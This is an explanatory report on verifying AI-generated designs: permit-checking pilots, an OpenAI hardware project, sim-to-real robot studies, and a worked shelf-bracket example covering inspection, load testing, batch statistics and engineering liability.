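
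### AI in the permit office

In 2025, Seattle piloted CivCheck, a commercial tool that avoids some of these problems by dividing the work. AI turns the drawings and forms into structured data, and ordinary software then applies fixed rules to the data. The pilot covered only houses and other small residential buildings, which follow a simpler building code than large buildings do.

The city tested the check for missing documents on 29 past applications. Its staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending them back. CivCheck found 48 of these (53%), missed 7, and had no rule for the other 35. The report's 87% success rate leaves out those 35.

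For the detailed review, the city compared CivCheck's results with its reviewers' final decisions on 57 applications. The two matched on 91.7% of 1,262 checks. In 1.9%, CivCheck flagged something the reviewers accepted. In the other 6.4%, it passed something the reviewers wanted corrected, an average of more than one missed correction per application.

Those percentages are shares of all the checks, most of which may have been easy passes. If the reviewers wanted corrections in 20% of the checks, for example, CivCheck missed about a third of the faults. A design that passes CivCheck may therefore still need corrections before it is approved.

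The city also estimated how much time the tool could save.

| Stage | Median time now | With the pilot's checks | With broader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing documents | 54.5 days | 29 days | 8 days |
| Detailed review | 161 days | 146 days | 117 days |

These projections assume that applicants fix every fault CivCheck finds. Detailed review speeds up less because several teams work in parallel and the review can't finish until the slowest one does. The city recommended a larger trial, but only of the check for missing documents.

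The pilot's list of common faults is also useful for checking AI-generated house designs. In the sampled applications, the most common zoning fault was a building that covered too much of its plot (75%). The most common residential code faults were problems with smoke alarms and carbon monoxide alarms (44% each). Only 6% had faulty stair treads or risers. A generated floor plan normally shows neither the plot nor the alarms, so it could pass every check in the previous studies and still have the faults that most often delay a permit.

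Los Angeles is trying a similar tool, Archistar's eCheck, to speed up rebuilding after the 2025 wildfires. Homeowners can use it before they formally apply, according to the City of Los Angeles' *City Launches Beta Testing of AI Tool to Further Expedite Palisades Rebuilding*. When the surrounding county started its own pilot, it told residents that results could take up to 10 business days and that their plans would help train the AI model (LA County, 2025). The tool can check stairs, alarms and minimum room sizes, but it couldn't yet check structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, according to slides from LA County (2026). Later slides from the county still include human review.

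### From image to building

Many architects who use AI images don't expect anyone to build directly from them. In an early 2023 issue, Azure magazine asked whether such designs could be built and answered, "Probably not, but that's not the point." The designer Andrew Kudless told the magazine that visionary architecture is valuable even when it is only aspirational. He also liked the idea of clients making images to show what they want, because that starts a conversation about shared goals.

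In an article published by Sacyr, a Spanish construction company, the architect Kory Bieg compares AI-generated images to the sketch an architect draws on a napkin at a first meeting. Bieg accepts that turning a flat image into a complete building takes a lot of work, but sees no harm in a napkin sketch that is detailed and realistic.

That defence is fair as long as the client knows the rendering is a sketch. Unlike a few lines on a napkin, a realistic rendering looks finished even if nobody has thought about the stairs, the foundations or the budget, and a client who has become attached to it may resent every later change.

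Some firms already treat the image as a separate stage. Hollwich, of the architecture firm HWKN, told the American Institute of Architects that the firm uses AI for early ideas, then moves to building information modeling (BIM) and other 3D models. Hollwich sees a missing link between the AI's vision and "the rational", but expects someone to supply it soon. Hollwich also says that clients pay little for early design work, so the time AI saves reduces the architect's losses.

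At least one team has taken an AI image all the way to a built structure. According to Arturo Tedeschi's *AI DESIGNED AND BUILT*, the project began with pictures from the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The team turned them into a mesh with edge-detection software and refined it by hand. The program StudFinder then converted the mesh into parts that a factory could make and produced files for the machines. designboom's *arturo tedeschi collaborates with stud-io and wies offsite* describes the result as a complex steel frame. The geometry and the construction limits came from the steps after image generation.

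An architect can do some of the checks before those steps. For example, a generated picture might show a narrow house that looks about 5 m deep, with a straight stair running from front to back. Even under the looser limits for houses, a stair for a 3.2 m storey needs 4.06 m of horizontal length, and a 0.9 m landing at each end brings the total to almost 5.9 m. The architect can work out that the stair has to turn or the house has to be deeper before showing the client the picture.

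## Having the design reviewed, made and measured

The bracket's arm is now 12 mm thick, instead of the 5 mm the AI tool first generated, and the pocket measures 20.3 × 12.3 mm to leave room for it. All the checks so far have used a file, so they don't show which plate the workshop has in stock, whether the metal is the right alloy, or whether the wall will hold the screws. Finding out takes up to five more steps: a review by the manufacturer, a prototype, measurement of the first finished part, load tests and, if there will be many brackets, a pilot batch.

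### Review by the manufacturer

The user has to send the workshop both the STEP file and a drawing that states the alloy and tolerances. The machinist can then check the part against the available machines, cutters and stock.

Suppose the workshop stocks plate 12.7 mm (half an inch) thick. An arm cut from it would be stronger, with a safety factor of 3.0 instead of 2.6, but it wouldn't fit a 12.3 mm pocket. Either the workshop mills 0.7 mm off the plate or the user widens the pocket. The software checks couldn't have detected this mismatch because nobody had entered the plate's thickness. The machinist will also think about how to clamp the part, which *MillBill*'s simulation left out.

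A workshop that accepts the order has judged only that it can cut the arm. Usually nobody there has considered whether the arm will hold 50 kg.

### The device OpenAI designed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published on 3 November 2026, gives an example of what such a review can find. In a side project that took less than a week, two members of the company's hardware team used GPT-6 Astra to design a device for talking to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They wanted to know whether Astra could produce a device without any direct human edits to the design.

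凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists what the model did. Astra helped work out what the device needed to do, and styled it with ideas from games, toys and OpenAI's recent work with the company Work Louder. It designed the case and the internal structure that holds the components in place, chose the electronic components, and laid out a circuit board to fit the case. It also designed the user interface and wrote the software that runs the device and connects it to Codex.

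A contract manufacturer made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. The prototype worked, according to Parolari (2026) in *OpenAI puso a GPT-6 y Astra a diseñar un dispositivo electrónico*. But the design needed several rounds of review and revision to get it ready for production, because Astra had not consistently allowed for tolerances, details needed during assembly, or the manufacturer's production limits.

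All three depend partly on facts about a particular factory. The result is more worrying if the team had given Astra those facts. If they hadn't, a list of the factory's limits at the start might have saved a round or two.

It's hard to conclude much more, because the account is OpenAI's own and gives no defect count. The reviewers may have corrected a few tight clearances or a case that wouldn't close. "No direct human edits" is also consistent with a lot of human help, since the two staff could still reject a version and ask for another. OpenAI also says that its hardware teams' use of its models, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), has grown 23-fold since February. As Parolari points out, that doesn't mean productivity has grown by the same amount.

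OpenAI still wants engineers who can do this checking. Its job advertisement for a motor designer lists tolerance analysis and hands-on inspection among the preferred skills, along with an interest in using AI "with careful engineering review".

### How often simulated successes work when built

A plastic copy of the bracket is cheap and takes a few hours to print. It shows whether a screwdriver can reach the screws and whether the arm slides back out of the pocket. It doesn't show whether the aluminium arm will be strong enough, or whether a 0.3 mm gap is right, since the printer's errors can be that large.

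Prototypes reveal more about designs that move. Zhang and colleagues note that mechanisms that work in simulation may jam or fail to engage when built, because simulated friction is approximate and real parts are affected by manufacturing tolerances, misalignment and variable materials. They printed several of their AI-designed mechanisms, including a two-digit counter and a gravity-driven timer, but only as examples, so they report no success rate.

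In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) at MIT asked four AI agents to design small robots from 132 types of toy-brick parts and motors, plus a 3D-printed part if the first attempts failed. Each robot had to cross an obstacle, such as a wall, a gap or a seesaw, by following a fixed, timed program. The ten obstacles each had three levels of difficulty. When a design passed in simulation, the researchers built it by hand and gave it up to three tries at a real copy of the obstacle, counting one success as a pass.

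The first version of the simulator relied on public data and estimates for the parts. Fifteen robots passed in simulation, but none crossed the real obstacle in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears moved out of contact. One of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then asked for simple measurements of the parts. A friction pin, for example, could resist only about 4.5 N mm of twisting, not the 24.5 N mm assumed. The agent corrected the simulator using these measurements and videos of real runs, and the researchers used the corrected version for the main experiment.

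| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed in simulation | Worked when built | Share of simulated passes that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| Level 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Level 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 120 | 86 | 57 | 66% |

Even with the better simulator, a third of the designs that passed did not work, and at the hardest level more than half failed. Before any redesign, fewer than half of the 120 tasks ended with a working robot.

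The robots failed because of problems such as uneven assembly, gears fitted too tightly, bending, and parts that worked loose. A simulation of the design as drawn can't predict all of these, because the built robot never exactly matched the design file. Robots with fewer pieces tended to do better. When every working robot was compared with every failed one, the working robot had fewer pieces in about two-thirds of the pairs. This may be partly because harder obstacles call for more complicated machines.

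The simulator sometimes underestimated robots too. Each agent also designed one robot to cross all ten obstacles, and two of these four robots crossed one more obstacle in reality than in simulation. The main experiment can't show how often the simulator rejected a good design, because the researchers built only the designs that had passed.

Next, the researchers showed the agents videos of their failures at the first two levels. An agent could correct its copy of the simulator only if the correction made the old design fail in simulation as it had in the video. For instance, after a video showed its spoked wheels spinning against a ridge, Opus 5.5 lowered the friction value from 0.39 to 0.30 and designed a different kind of wheel that crossed the ridge. One round of redesign cut the failures from 18 to 5 and raised the share of working robots from 73% to 93%.

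That 93% doesn't predict how well new designs would do, since each redesign faced the same obstacle the original had failed on. Some failures came from assembly errors, which a careful rebuild of the old design might have fixed.

Physical tests on this scale are slow but feasible. Nehme and colleagues estimate that they spent 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 robots, a little under two hours each. A shelf bracket is much easier to simulate than a moving robot, so there is no reason to expect a third of simulated brackets to fail. The early result of 0 out of 15 is a more relevant warning, because the bracket's simulation, like the one behind that result, uses catalogue values that nobody has compared with the real part.

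A smaller study had better results on an easier task. *IDfRA* (2025) presents a system that designs block structures for a robot arm to stack. In simulation, the arm completed three of six structures in all ten trials and the other three in at least seven. Four designs, including a burger and the Taj Mahal, were also physically built without any change to the plan, but four successes are too few to establish a success rate.

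### Measuring the first part

The workshop or the user should measure the first finished arm and block before assembling them. Aerospace manufacturers call this first article inspection. They compare every dimension on the drawing with the real part, keep the results, and repeat the affected measurements when the design, the process or the factory changes.

Measuring the bracket could show a pocket that narrows towards the bottom because a long cutter bent, or an arm that warped when it came out of the clamp. It could also show that somebody misread the drawing, as Astra did when it took an upside-down 6 for a 9.

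Measuring instruments have errors too. If a dimension must lie between $a$ and $b$, and the instrument may be wrong by up to $e$, the cautious rule is to accept the part only if the reading $m$ satisfies

$$a+e\le m\le b-e$$

The pocket's width is 20.3 ± 0.1 mm. With a calliper accurate to 0.03 mm, an acceptable reading lies between 20.23 and 20.37 mm. If the reading is 20.39 mm, the pocket may or may not be too wide, and the user needs a more accurate instrument to find out.

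Measurements show only whether the part matches the drawing. If the drawing leaves out the screw holes, an arm without them will still pass inspection.

### Loading the bracket

For the load test, someone screws the block to the kind of wall it's meant for, hangs 50 kg from the free end of the arm, and measures how far the end drops. Bending of the arm should account for at most 0.8 mm of the drop. Any further movement comes from the pocket, the screws or the wall, which the simulation didn't include. The arm should spring back completely when the weight is removed.

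This test can also reveal that an arm was made from soft, annealed 6061 instead of 6061-T6. The two versions have the same dimensions and weight and are about equally stiff, so callipers, scales and a light load can't distinguish them. Under 500 N, however, the soft arm would not spring back fully.

Loading a spare arm until it bends permanently is a worthwhile test. The beam formula predicts that permanent bending will start at about 1,300 N, or about 1,000 N if there is a screw hole where the arm leaves the block. A much lower measured load would mean the metal is weaker than the supplier stated or something is missing from the calculation.

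One copy may not be typical, so researchers often test several. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) describes a test of AI-generated beams that used three printed copies of each design. Each beam rested on two supports while a machine pressed on the middle. A comparison beam, designed from the physics alone, was the stiffest, as the simulation had predicted. But the simulated and measured stiffness values were in different units, so the test supports the simulation's ranking but not its prediction of how far each beam would bend.

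A life test checks for slow crack growth, which the stress check did not cover. Ten loadings a day for 20 years is 73,000 loadings. A machine that applies one per second would finish in about 20 hours.

### From one good bracket to a batch

One successful bracket says little about the next hundred. If $n$ randomly chosen brackets all pass a test, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

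$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Brackets tested, all passing | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Recording the load at which each bracket bends gives much more information than recording only a pass or fail. If ten arms all bend permanently at between 1,250 and 1,350 N, a failure at 500 N is very unlikely. If the test showed only that all ten passed at 500 N, a failure rate of up to 26% would still be plausible.

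A pilot batch can also reveal a worn cutter. If the average pocket shrinks from 20.30 to 20.22 mm, most pockets may still pass inspection, but the workshop should change the cutter before arms start to jam. The batch also shows whether people who had no part in the design can assemble the bracket correctly from the instructions.

### Who answers for the result

In most countries, the company that puts a product on the market is responsible for its safety, whether a person or a program designed it. Nobody can hold an AI tool responsible if a shelf it designed falls.

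In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a drawing takes responsibility for it. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans that are outside their competence or that they did not direct and control. In 2024, its ethics board considered the case of an engineer who used AI-assisted drafting software and reviewed the results only briefly. The client then found that some dimensions didn't match and safety features were missing. The board did not object to the use of the software, but concluded that the engineer had failed to stay in proper charge of the work.

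Many engineers in American manufacturing don't need a licence, so a shelf bracket can be sold without an engineer's seal, and the company is then responsible for it. Whether or not an engineer seals the design, reviewers should be able to reproduce the critical results without the AI tool. For the bracket, that means calculating the bending stress by hand, checking the supplier's certificate for the alloy, and approving a specific version of the file.

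Product certification applies to the object itself, whether a person or an AI designed it. In the European Union, products such as toys, machinery and medical devices must carry a CE mark. Manufacturers can often assess lower-risk products themselves, but an independent body must assess many higher-risk ones. Certification companies such as UL test samples and then inspect the factory, because later units may differ from the samples. Medical device makers must generally also show that the device meets its specification and, separately, that it meets its users' needs, with tests on production units or their equivalent.

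These rules make late changes expensive. If someone asks the AI tool for a slightly lighter version of the arm, the result is a different part, and the earlier tests may no longer count.

### How much checking is enough

How much checking a part needs depends on what happens if it fails. The table lists a suggested minimum for each of four levels of consequence, though the law may require more.

| If it fails | Example | Checks on the file | Physical checks | Who approves it |
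|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wastes a part | Ornament | Valid solid, size, limits of the process | Make one and look at it | The user |
| Something breaks, but nobody gets hurt | Pen holder, phone stand | Also fit and a rough strength estimate | Load one to twice its expected load | The user, or the company selling it |
| Someone could get hurt | Shelf bracket, bicycle frame | Also tolerances, a simulation with a fine enough mesh, and a separate calculation | Measure the first part, load several until they fail, run a life test and make a pilot batch | A competent engineer |
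| A patient could get hurt | Splint, stent | Also the risk analysis that regulators require | Also tests on production units, including their effect on the body | The manufacturer and, for most devices, a regulator or independent body |

An object's row depends on the harm it could do if it failed, which its name often doesn't show. A heavy ornament that hangs above a cot belongs in the third row. The brick-patterned pen holder that Faruqi and colleagues found too weak can stay in the second row, because it would only spill pens if it broke.

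The bracket is in the third row because 50 kg could fall on somebody. Someone who needs only one bracket can skip the pilot batch, but should still measure the parts, have someone competent check the calculation, and hang 75 kg from the arm before putting anything on the shelf.
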